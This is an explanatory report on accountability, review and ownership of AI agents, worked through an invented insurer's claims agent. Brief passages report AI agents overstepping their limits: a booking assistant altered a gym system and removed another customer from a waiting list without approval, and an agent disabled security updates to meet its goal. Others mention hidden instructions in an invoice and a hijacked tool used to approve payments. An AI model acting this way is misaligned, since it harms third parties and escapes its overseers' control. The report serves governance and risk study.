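# Governing AI agents in large organisations: accountability, review, procedures and change

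## AI agents at work and the checks organisations already have

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act through software tools as well as produce text. Insurers, banks and online marketplaces now give agents work that clerks and programmers used to do, such as reading submitted documents, answering customers, changing records and writing code. Governing an agent means deciding who answers for it, what it may do on the organisation's behalf, who checks its work and how to change it safely. Large organisations have long had such rules for their staff, but it is not clear how many of them still work when software does the job.

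The term "agent" has no agreed definition, as Raji and Bashir (2026) found when they reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers for *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. They quote a January 2026 framework in which the Singapore government acknowledges the lack of consensus and instead lists common features: agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

Two features of AI agents matter most for an organisation. The first is that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) decides which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is running, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). In a payroll program, a programmer fixed the steps in advance. The second is that an agent's actions have effects outside the conversation. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*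 (2026) defines an agent partly as a system that calls other systems and changes their state, so that its errors pass into records and later decisions.

### One claim, step by step

At an invented insurer, an AI agent handles 2,000 home-insurance claims a day and may pay up to £500 on each without anyone's approval. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, whether it built or bought the agent. A claims manager runs the claims department. Adjusters, who assess damage and decide what a policy covers, take the claims the agent cannot settle. A software team connects the agent to the insurer's systems, and an outside company, the vendor, supplies the agent's model. Risk staff look for what could go wrong and challenge the department's plans. Auditors check afterwards whether everyone, including the risk staff, followed the rules.

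Suppose a washing-machine hose bursts and ruins a customer's kitchen floor. The customer sends photographs and a repair quote for £440. The agent has a standing instruction from the software team to settle claims according to the policy and the claims handbook, pay up to £500, and pass everything else to an adjuster. The model uses the instruction and the claim to produce a plan: look up the policy, check that it covers leaks, compare the quote with usual prices, then pay the claim or refer it to an adjuster.

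The model cannot open the policy database itself, so its first tool call is a request written in a fixed format. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model uses to work out its next step. The result shows that the policy is active, that it covers leaks, and that the customer pays the first £100. The model then checks the quote, calls the payment tool to pay £340, writes to the customer and closes the file. If the database had shown that the policy lapsed two days before the leak, the model would instead have asked the customer a question or referred the claim to an adjuster.

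Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that this loop of planning, acting and observing separates an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means that it produces output that would count as planning if a person produced it, and does not imply human-like understanding.

The cases in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* range from a handful of steps to thousands, and the result of an early step affects the later ones. If the policy search returns the record of another customer with the same name, the payment will be wrong even if every later step is done correctly. Someone who checks only the payment will not find the error.

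### Advising, preparing and executing

Agents' actions differ in what has to happen before a mistake takes effect. On a £4,000 roof claim, the invented agent might only advise, telling an adjuster that the policy seems to cover the damage. It might prepare an action by filling in the payment form and leaving it for the adjuster to release. On the kitchen floor claim, it executes the action by sending the £340 itself. Bad advice does harm once somebody believes it, and a badly prepared form does harm once the adjuster releases it, which takes one click. A wrongly executed payment leaves the account before anyone has looked at it.

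In Raji and Bashir's holiday example, a system that only generates text can draw up an itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a software engineering distinction between read operations, such as searching and retrieving, and write operations, such as sending messages and modifying records. The two divisions do not quite match. Saving a draft letter is a write operation, yet nothing reaches the customer. Changing a claim's status to "accepted" only modifies a record, but if the payment system pays all accepted claims overnight, the change amounts to making a payment. To place an action at the right level, one has to ask what will happen next if no person intervenes.

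In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse this. An assistant that could only give advice would have had to report that the class was full.

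Lawyers writing for Mondaq observe that once an agent can carry out actions, checking whether its output is acceptable is no longer enough. The organisation must also ask what the agent may do on its behalf, and under what conditions. The permitted actions are the agent's delegated authority.

In mid-2026 most firms kept that authority narrow. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, marketplaces and start-ups, and found that they used agents in two main ways. Inside the firm, agents did work whose output staff could review or a program could test, such as code and research. Agents that dealt with outsiders had tightly limited, high-volume jobs, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering queries from a handbook. Adoption itself is no longer rare. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites a Cambridge survey in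 which 52 per cent of finance firms already used agents.

The invented insurer has gone further than most of the firms Reid and colleagues describe, and further than the official advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Two thousand £500 payments a day come to £1 million, even though each one sounds low-risk.

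### The checks built for people

Insurers have always had staff who overpay, misread policies or steal, and they have established defences against these problems. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out such defences systematically. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, sets these rules for federal agencies and keeps them consistent with the COSO framework, which many private companies follow.

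A job description states what an employee is there to do. It reflects the principle that managers should delegate only as much authority as the work requires. Under GAO's rules, a senior official who delegates a responsibility is still accountable for it. Spending limits cap an employee's authority at a set amount. An adjuster might settle claims up to £5,000 alone and need the claims manager's signature above that. Separation of duties divides a transaction so that no one person controls all of it. Whoever starts a payment cannot approve it, and someone else reviews the record. GAO concedes that this cannot give complete protection, because two employees may collude.

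Records let a later reader reconstruct who did what and why. Managers supervise the work continuously and back this up with appraisals and, where necessary, discipline. In an audit, people who do not run the department examine its work and records afterwards.

Some of these checks, such as spending limits, stop an error before it takes effect, while others, such as audits, find it later. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, and notes that the value of finding an error late depends on how quickly it is corrected.

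### Where an agent differs from an employee

The people who designed these checks could assume certain things about employees, most obviously that they work at human speed. An adjuster who closes 20 claims a day makes mistakes slowly enough that colleagues, complaining customers and a monthly file review can roughly keep up. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* puts the time for a single agent action at between about 100 milliseconds and several seconds. If the invented insurer's auditors examine files once a month, the agent will handle some 40,000 claims between examinations.

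Reading every claim isn't practical either. At five minutes each, reading 2,000 claims a day would take about 167 hours, or full-time work for more than twenty people. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told central bankers in June 2026 that putting a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, CNA reported. Ordinary software is also fast, but it follows fixed steps that testers can check beforehand.

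A deployer can run any number of instances of an agent from one specification. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw then repeats across all of them, which would not happen in a workforce of people who think independently. Suppose the claims agent misreads an exclusion that affects 3 per cent of claims. It would make 60 wrong decisions a day, all wrong in the same way. Among a hundred human adjusters, only a few would misread the exclusion, and the inconsistency between their decisions would be a warning.

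Copies also weaken separation of duties, because a second agent that approves the first one's proposals may make the same mistake without any collusion. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Agents that share a flaw can still be unpredictable in detail. The five countries' cyber agencies warn that identical instructions can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model and differences in the surrounding information. An investigator who reruns a mishandled claim may therefore get the correct result.

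An employee also has a lasting identity. Over the years, a claims manager learns that one adjuster is generous with roof claims and another is careless with dates, and supervises them accordingly. An instance of an agent, by contrast, may exist only for the length of one claim. Some agents start other agents to do part of the work, and the people who run them do not always see this happen. If all these agents share one login, the records will show little more than that "the agent" paid the claim.

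The cyber agencies describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent not on a trusted list.

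Finally, GAO expects managers to enforce accountability through appraisal and discipline, but Reid and colleagues state that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents. The claims manager can switch an agent off more quickly than they could dismiss an employee, but that possibility will not make the agent more careful. Any deterrent has to work on the people who build, configure and run it.

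Software has no wish to enrich itself, but an outsider can exploit an agent's authority to make payments by hiding instructions in a document it reads, such as a repair invoice. An agent can also meet its target in a way nobody wanted. The cyber agencies give the example of an agent that must keep a system running and disables security updates because they require a restart.

### What carries over

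Many of the checks organisations already have still apply to agents. Reid and colleagues list four practices that organisations can extend to agents without reinventing them: giving each role the least access it needs, separating duties, keeping audit trails, and investigating suppliers before relying on them. The cyber agencies also want organisations to include agents in their existing security frameworks, but warn that governance designed for people does not always transfer to agents.

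The existing checks that transfer best to AI agents are those that limit the action itself, regardless of the character of whoever takes it. A payment system that rejects anything above £500 works equally well on an ambitious adjuster and a language model, and it works as fast as the agent does. Separation of duties usually still works, provided the second party is really different from the first and not another copy of it. The duty to keep records is also unchanged, though the agencies note that agents' logs grow so long and repetitive that it is hard to find anything useful in them. The checks that suffer most are those that rely on a manager knowing the person, on a person's fear of consequences, or on there being time to notice a problem.

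### What a check needs

A check on a person or an agent needs a standard, someone able to apply it, and the power to act on the result. GAO asks for both the standard and the power to act when it tells managers to evaluate performance against expected standards and address deviations in good time.

For the £340 payment, the standard is the policy wording and any guidance in the claims handbook on reasonable repair costs. If that guidance is only "use judgement", a reviewer can disagree with the agent but can hardly show that it broke a rule. To apply the standard, the reviewer also needs knowledge of floors and leaks, access to the agent's steps as well as its final letter, and enough time. A risk officer who has never assessed a claim may have that access and still miss the error. Somebody must also be able to stop the payment, recover the money or suspend the agent. If an auditor finds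 the 60 misread claims but can only write a memorandum, the agent will go on misreading about as many each day.

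## What accountability means when an AI agent acts

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars of public administration use the word more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where the person "accountable" for an AI agent may be the one who caused its mistake, ran it, deserves the blame or has to pay. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition also works for a company.

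### The parts of the definition

The actor is the person or organisation that gives the account. The forum is whoever receives it, such as a manager, auditor, regulator or court. The forum need not have assigned the actor its work. For example, a court can make the invented insurer explain how it handled a claim, even though no court asked it to handle claims.

Most organisations answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An account that satisfies one forum may be useless to another. If the claims agent pays too little, for example, the customer wants the rest of the money, a regulator wants to know whether the insurer broke a rule, and the directors may care most about the cost.

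An account differs from publicity because the actor has a duty to explain. The actor must supply the facts and, after a failure, the reasons. The forum can then challenge both and reach a judgement, which may be favourable. By contrast, a company that issues a press release chooses what goes into it, and no particular person or body can demand a reply.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens includes consequences, because an actor who can never face any is only volunteering information. They need only be possible, so a claims manager whose explanation satisfies the directors was still accountable to them. Consequences can be informal, such as a damaged career, and they can come from someone other than the forum that questioned the actor. Audit offices, for example, usually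 cannot enforce their findings, but parliament can act on them. The same applies to the insurer's auditors if they cannot suspend the agent themselves but the directors can.

By this standard, some useful arrangements are not accountability. A complete log of the claims agent's actions is only transparency until a particular person can read it and question somebody about it. The £500 payment limit is a control that works without anyone having to give an explanation.

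An AI agent is poorly suited to being the accountable party. When asked why it refused a claim, it will produce an explanation, but that explanation is newly generated text and may not match what led to the refusal. Consequences do not deter the agent either, so a person or an organisation has to account for its actions.

### One wrongly refused claim

Suppose the invented insurer also lets its agent refuse small claims when the policy plainly excludes the damage. A pipe joint under a customer's bath gives way overnight and the water brings down part of the ceiling below. The repair quote is £450, and the plumber's report mentions "an old joint". The policy excludes damage from gradual wear. A sentence in the claims handbook limits this to leaks that have gone on for weeks, but the software team cut that sentence when shortening the handbook for the agent. The agent applies the exclusion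 and refuses the claim. An adjuster would have paid £350, the quote less the £100 that the customer bears.

The plumber's choice of words was one of several causes of the refusal, but the plumber does not have to explain that choice to anyone. Causing an outcome therefore does not make a person accountable for it. A person can also be accountable for an outcome without having caused it. For example, a claims manager who never saw the file may still have to explain to the directors why the department refused a valid claim.

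The agent's task was to assess the claim, and somebody in the software team had the task of keeping its instructions in line with the handbook. A task is work that somebody should do, while accountability concerns what they did. People can have a task for years without anyone asking how they carried it out.

Moral blame needs a fault, such as carelessness or bad faith. The programmer who shortened the handbook may have been careless. Or the programmer may have asked an adjuster whether the sentence mattered, and the adjuster, thinking of colleagues who all knew the rule by heart, may have said no. In that case the refusal would be just as wrong and the department would still owe an explanation, but it would be hard to find anyone who deserved more than a mild reproach.

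Legal liability is a legal duty to pay, put something right or suffer a penalty. The insurer owes the customer £350 under the policy, whatever the reason for the refusal. It could pay within the hour without ever explaining what went wrong, but that would not help the next customer with a leaking joint. The claims manager has to explain what went wrong but does not personally owe the customer any money.

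### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has three steps:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen what it would do.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over a particular act of a machine that learns.
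3. So nobody is to blame for that act.

The first step fits how people judge accidents with ordinary machines. If a driver has looked after a car properly and its brakes fail without warning, few would blame the driver. For the second step, Matthias argued that with neural networks and similar techniques, neither the maker nor the operator can predict the machine's future behaviour, even in principle. In the ceiling claim, no programmer wrote a rule that an old joint means gradual wear. The vendor trained the model without seeing the insurer's policy. The software team wrote the instructions but could not work out in advance how the model would read every plumber's report.

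Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which was unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. According to the summary of this argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

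One reply is that the argument leaves out the decisions people made before the agent read the plumber's report. They had decided to use the agent, to let it refuse claims and to send the refusals out unchecked. Society may be unable to give up learning machines, but the insurer could easily have left refusals to its adjusters. The insurer could also foresee roughly how many refusals would be wrong, though nobody could have predicted that this claim would be one of them. If the agent refuses 300 claims a day and tests showed that 1 per cent of its refusals were mistaken, the insurer knew to expect about three wrong refusals every day and accepted them when it switched the agent on.

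This seems to me to be the right answer for most of a claims agent's mistakes, which are of familiar kinds.

It is weaker when a failure surprises everybody despite careful testing, or when the vendor changes the model without telling the insurer, which is then running a system it did not choose.

Another reply separates answering from blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend what they call strict moral answerability. On this view, the principal (whoever the agent acts for) owes an explanation whether or not it was at fault, because it could have taken precautions beforehand. It could set rules and constraints, and specify when the agent must hand a matter to a person. Afterwards it could inspect the results and revise the rules. Someone who holds this view can accept all of Matthias's conclusions about blame and still require the insurer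 to explain the refused claim.

Baum and colleagues also consider objections, one of which concerns moral luck. Two insurers may take identical precautions, but only the one that happens to receive the awkward claim has to answer for a mistake. That seems tolerable, because an insurer that took good care can show this when it explains itself. The objection that rules may create an illusion of control is more serious. If the agent's instructions made little difference to how it read the plumber's report, the insurer was less able to take precautions than it believed. But it could have kept the agent from handling refusals, so it still has to answer for the mistake.

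Others would shift responsibility towards the companies that make the technology. A 2025 policy brief from interface, a European think tank, cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. The brief recommends a similar shift for AI agents that leave their users little control. Matthias has also moved in this direction, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. But the comparison with a car's occupant fits a person using a ready-made assistant better than an insurer that wrote its agent's instructions and decided how much the agent could pay out.

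### Many hands

Blame can also be impossible to assign in an organisation that uses no learning machines. Bovens describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who did what. The name comes from a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson on the moral responsibility of public officials. Bovens describes committee members who follow the practices they find, add a rule of their own and leave before anyone learns that it works badly.

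Many people shaped how the agent handled the ceiling claim. One employee drafted the exclusion and another wrote the handbook. The programmer shortened it, the vendor trained the model, and the claims manager allowed the agent to refuse claims. A risk officer accepted a test on 300 old claims, of which only four involved leaks. Together, these people had enough control and knowledge to prevent the mistake, but none of them had enough alone. This case differs from Matthias's gap, in which nobody has the necessary foresight. Better records would help with this problem of many hands, because they would show who removed the sentence and who could have noticed.

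Responsibility can also extend to outside suppliers. An October 2026 guide from the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, divides it among user organisations, integrators, product companies, toolmakers, cloud providers and model providers. *Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide* (Das, 2026) reports that the council considers it legally flawed to treat liability as a choice between the user and its suppliers.

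According to Bovens, a forum can deal with the problem of many hands in four ways. It can hold the whole organisation to account, so it doesn't have to identify the individuals responsible. It can start with the person at the top, who answers to outsiders and then questions subordinates. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, though this would be unfair to an adjuster who had nothing to do with the agent. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, which is the fairest method but needs the most evidence.

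For that last method, Baum and colleagues usefully divide failures into specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which points to a different place where responsibility may lie. In the ceiling claim, it would be a specification failure if the claims department never stated the rule about weeks, a translation failure if the software team lost it on the way to the agent, a compliance failure if the model had the rule and did not follow it, and an inspection failure if nobody looked at the refusals afterwards. Here the software team lost the rule, but the test with only four leaks suggests that inspection was also weak, so two people may each owe part of the explanation.

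### The person nearest the mistake

The search for a responsible individual can also lead an organisation to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

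Suppose the insurer responds to complaints by having an adjuster confirm each day's 300 refusals in an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The screen shows the agent's summary, "gradual wear, excluded", but not the plumber's report. When the customer with the ruined ceiling complains, the file has the adjuster's name on it, and the easiest explanation is that the adjuster approved the refusal.

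This arrangement meets every part of Bovens's definition. The adjuster is an actor, the claims manager is a forum, and the process includes questions, a judgement and possibly a warning letter. The definition covers whether somebody is accountable, but not whether they ought to be, which depends on what they knew and could have changed. Baum and colleagues use the theory of meaningful human control, which requires at least one person in the chain of design or operation to understand what the system can do and to be in a suitable position to bear responsibility. The adjuster with 12 seconds does not meet that requirement, though the manager who designed the hour of confirmations might.

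An organisation trying to close the responsibility gap can therefore create a crumple zone if it attaches a person's name to each decision without giving that person real control. The way people talk about agents can make this easier. An article on AIhub argues that calling software autonomous helps to deflect responsibility, while the workers who support the software remain exposed to liability.

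### The organisation answers as a whole

Courts and regulators often avoid these puzzles by treating the organisation as a single actor. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024 and which International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business* recounts. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's statements because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

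If Air Canada had won, Moffatt would have had only a piece of software to hold responsible. The tribunal did not need to ask who had written the chatbot's answer or whether anyone could have foreseen it. Its decision binds only the parties, and the chatbot gave information but carried out no transaction. Still, there seems to be little reason to hold a company responsible for what its software tells a customer but not for the software's refusal of the customer's claim.

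The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has since taken the same position on agents. Its March 2026 guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, makes a business responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

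The guidance gives an example close to the invented insurer's case: an agent that processes refund requests. The CMA expects the business to build customers' legal and contractual rights into the agent's design, and to have someone with appropriate experience review its exchanges regularly. If the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns policy, the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions. The ceiling claim involves much the same error. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance is not legally binding, although the consumer law behind it is.

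The CMA can also impose fines and order redress under powers that cover consumer law in general. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that between April and October 2026 the fines came to more than £11.8 million and the redress to over £2.3 million.

On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the regulators of financial services, data protection and communications issued a statement through their shared body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) concerns personal AI agents, which act for consumers by shopping or dealing with companies. According to *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026), the regulators' position is that organisations that deploy agents remain responsible for complying with existing rules. In November, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the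 UK, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to such products as to any other.

Personal agents will complicate the insurer's position. If a customer's own agent files the ceiling claim and leaves out a photograph of the burst joint, two agents have contributed to the refusal, and the insurer controls only one. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that the regulators want businesses to consider who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. It also describes a separate DRCF report on consumers and AI, which found that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved. Some respondents to the DRCF wanted traceable logs of what each agent did.

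It is less clear how much of the cost a deployer can pass to its vendor. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider's updated terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The law firm contrasts these terms with a bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026. The bill would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack other systems. A proposed EU directive on AI liability has been withdrawn, according to AIhub. The customer is not a party to the insurer's contract with its vendor and can still seek the £350 from the insurer, whatever the terms of that contract.

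Treating the organisation as one actor gives the customer somebody to complain to, but doesn't settle who inside it is responsible. The insurer pays the refund or fine whether the mistake began with the software team, the claims manager or the vendor. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the UK's financial regulator holds a firm's senior managers, as well as the firm, responsible for compliance, even when a third party supplied the system. Even so, the insurer can pay the customer with the ruined ceiling in full and still leave the sentence about weeks out of the agent's instructions, unless somebody inside has to explain why it is missing.

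## Assigning each agent to a named person

The owner of an AI agent is the named person at the deployer who is accountable for it. The invented insurer's directors, for example, need one person to ask why the sentence about weeks is missing from the agent's instructions.

Organisations have found it harder to limit accountability for AI to one person than to assign it at all. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) covers a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how those firms behave. In the survey, 84 per cent of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, but most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. Several people can sensibly share the work, but if the claims manager, the head of technology and a committee all "own" the claims agent, each can truthfully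 say they thought another was checking its refusals.

### What an owner needs

To answer for the agent's refusals, the claims manager needs to see the agent's stated reasons, the number of complaints and the number of refusals that adjusters overturn, and must be told about every change to the instructions or the model. A weekly total of claims paid and refused would not have revealed the mistake about leaks. Directors need a shorter version of this information. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA expects a firm's board to receive regular information on outcomes.

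The owner must also be able to interpret what they see. Mondaq reports that the FCA expects senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge how their department uses it, but not to master its technical detail. The claims manager knows that a leak through an old joint may not be gradual wear, but may not know that a model can apply a shortened instruction literally where an adjuster would have remembered the missing rule. Mondaq's *AI Governance* reports that Kate Jones, who heads the DRCF, has warned against assuming that someone who can do a task can also supervise AI doing it.

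Authority to stop the agent is hard to provide in practice. If the claims manager switches the agent off, people must handle 2,000 claims a day. At 20 claims each, that would take 100 adjusters, and an insurer that has moved most of its adjusters to other work cannot find that many at short notice. The manager will therefore hesitate to use the switch. If the software team builds a second switch that stops only the refusals, about 300 claims a day go back to people. That is work for 15 adjusters, so the manager is far more likely to use the second switch.

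Owning an agent also takes time. Reading 40 refusals a week at five minutes each would take the claims manager more than three hours. Doing the same for ten agents would fill most of a working week.

An owner also needs a personal stake, such as a bonus, a promotion or a professional reputation, that depends on the right result. If the claims manager's bonus rises with the number of claims the agent closes without an adjuster, the manager has a reason not to check refusals too carefully.

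### One entry in the agent register

An agent register is the organisation's list of its agents, with the owner, purpose, access and limits of each. The FCA encourages firms to keep such inventories so that they can monitor and manage their agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The invented insurer's entry for its claims agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
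|---|---|
| Agent and version | Home claims agent, release 14, live since 2 November 2026 |
| Owner | The claims manager, by name, with a named deputy |
| Responsible director | The operations director, by name |
| Purpose | To settle small home-insurance claims; excludes injury claims, suspected fraud and complaints |
| Access | Reads policies, claim files and customers' documents; changes claim files, sends letters and makes payments |
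| Limits | Pays up to £500 a claim; refuses a claim only if the policy plainly excludes the damage; passes all others to an adjuster |
| Instructions | Based on the March 2026 claims handbook, with a list of every passage left out |
| Model and vendor | The vendor's name, the model's version and the notice the vendor must give of changes |
| How to stop it | The owner, the deputy or the engineer on duty can stop all its work or only its refusals |
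| Next review | 1 February 2027, or sooner if the model, the limits or the owner changes |

The version matters because the agent that refused the ceiling claim may have changed by the time the customer complains. An investigator needs to know which instructions the agent had when it refused the claim.

The owner is a person, not a department, so that someone can be reached outside office hours. Posts also fall vacant. If the claims manager resigns and nobody updates the entry, the agent will go on paying claims with no one accountable for it, so the insurer might reasonably suspend any agent that has had no owner for more than a few days. The deputy covers holidays and illness.

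An agent's recorded purpose should be narrow enough to show when a proposed use falls outside it. "Improving customer service" is too broad because it would cover almost anything. If the marketing department wants the agent to advertise a more expensive policy in every settlement letter, a narrow purpose makes it clear that this is a new use, which the owner has to agree to first.

The access field should come from the insurer's systems, not from memory, because programmers often give software broad permissions during testing and forget to remove them. A monthly check of the entry against the agent's actual permissions would show, for instance, whether it can still change customers' bank details. The limits, by contrast, set out what the owner has agreed to answer for.

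The instructions field might have saved the ceiling claim, because the programmer would have had to list the sentence about weeks as an omission when filling it in. An adjuster who knew why the sentence mattered could then have objected.

A firm has to set the notice period for model changes in its contract with the vendor. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a group of industry experts that the Bank of England convenes, discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' changes, which often arrive at short notice. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends considering stronger contractual rights to advance warning.

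An incomplete register can be worse than none, because people trust it. The insurer may buy accounting software and learn a year later that the latest version contains an agent that approves invoices. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice apply to AI built into another system as well as to AI that a firm develops or buys separately. Temporary agents that the claims agent starts do not each need an entry, provided that the claims agent's owner is accountable for them too.

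### Who could own the claims agent

The claims manager can answer for whether an agent should refuse claims at all, what counts as a good decision and how many adjusters are available to take over from it, but cannot explain technical faults, such as why the payment tool sent the same £340 twice.

The head of technology could explain the double payment and can answer for the agent's logins, its records and how the switches work, but has no particular knowledge of what counts as gradual wear. Even so, responsibility for AI in UK finance tends to fall to a similar role. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the regulators see no need for a dedicated senior role for AI, so in many firms the focus is on the chief of operations, who normally oversees technology. According to Mondaq, the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in the business areas they run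 and to own the risks from the design stage. That suits the claims agent better, since the mistake about the ceiling was a mistake about insurance. For an agent that resets staff passwords, the head of technology would be the natural owner.

Some organisations appoint a chief AI officer, an executive who oversees AI across all departments. They can answer for the register, common standards and the choice of vendors. But with 60 agents in claims, recruitment and fraud detection, the chief AI officer would know most of them only from their entries in the register. Department heads might also conclude that AI is not their responsibility.

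A committee can answer for approving the agent on the evidence it had at the time, but it cannot watch the agent between meetings or be reached at short notice to stop the refusals.

The vendor can answer for how it tested the model, what weaknesses it knew about and when it made changes, but it never saw the handbook. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers as well as for financial firms, but these do not replace the insurer's own responsibility. Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding of AI they had developed themselves, compared with 24 per cent for AI from outside. The claims manager can explain what the insurer did to test the model before relying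 on it, but not how the model came to read "an old joint" as it did.

None of these candidates can answer for everything, so the insurer has to divide the duties and still make one person the final owner. It might do so as follows:

| Who | Duty | What they would have to explain about the ceiling claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims manager (final owner) | Decides what the agent is for and accepts the remaining risk | Why the agent could refuse claims and why nobody noticed the wrong refusals |
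| Software team leader | Turns the handbook into instructions | Why the team cut the sentence and whom it asked |
| Head of technology | Maintains logins, records and switches | Whether the records show what the agent read |
| Chief AI officer | Keeps the register and sets common standards | Why no standard required a list of omitted passages |
| Risk staff | Challenge the plans and the tests | Why they accepted a test with only four leaks |
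| Vendor | Supplies the model and gives notice of changes | Whether the model had changed |

According to Mondaq, the FCA will probably want firms to explain both who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. At the invented insurer, an experienced adjuster might do the daily checking while the claims manager remains the owner. The difference matters most where two people's duties meet. The sentence about weeks belonged to the claims department, but the software team removed it, so each could say the other should have noticed. The owner cannot shift responsibility in this way and has to explain what arrangement existed for catching such a deletion. Risk staff should not be the owner, because they would then be challenging their own decisions.

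### The Senior Managers regime

UK law already requires financial firms to assign responsibilities to named people. The Senior Managers regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. Regulators must approve the people who hold a firm's most senior posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities.

A senior manager also has a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The regulator can fine a manager who fails in this duty or ban them from similar work. To do so, it has to show that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that they did less than could reasonably be expected of someone in that post to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. An agent's mistake is therefore not enough by itself to penalise the manager.

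The invented claims manager is probably too junior to need a regulator's approval, so the register also names the operations director. Reasonable steps for the director might include asking before the launch how many leak claims the test contained, making sure the claims manager had time to read refusals, and acting when complaints rose, but would not include reading every claim.

The regime assumes that managers can influence what happens in their area, and agents change how they do so. In *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), Sheldon Mills, who led a review for the FCA's board, describes five roles that a person can have alongside AI. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts together with it. In the third role, AI compares options and makes a recommendation, but the person decides. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer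 monitors results while AI acts continuously within agreed limits. Mills finds that accountability becomes harder to trace as the person's role gets closer to that of observer, especially when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers.

When the claims agent pays £340 for a kitchen floor, none of the insurer's staff are involved, so nobody can take reasonable steps at that moment. Staff have to take them beforehand, by testing the agent and setting its limits, or afterwards, by reading samples of its decisions and correcting any problems they find. A director who keeps no record of these steps will find it difficult to prove that they happened.

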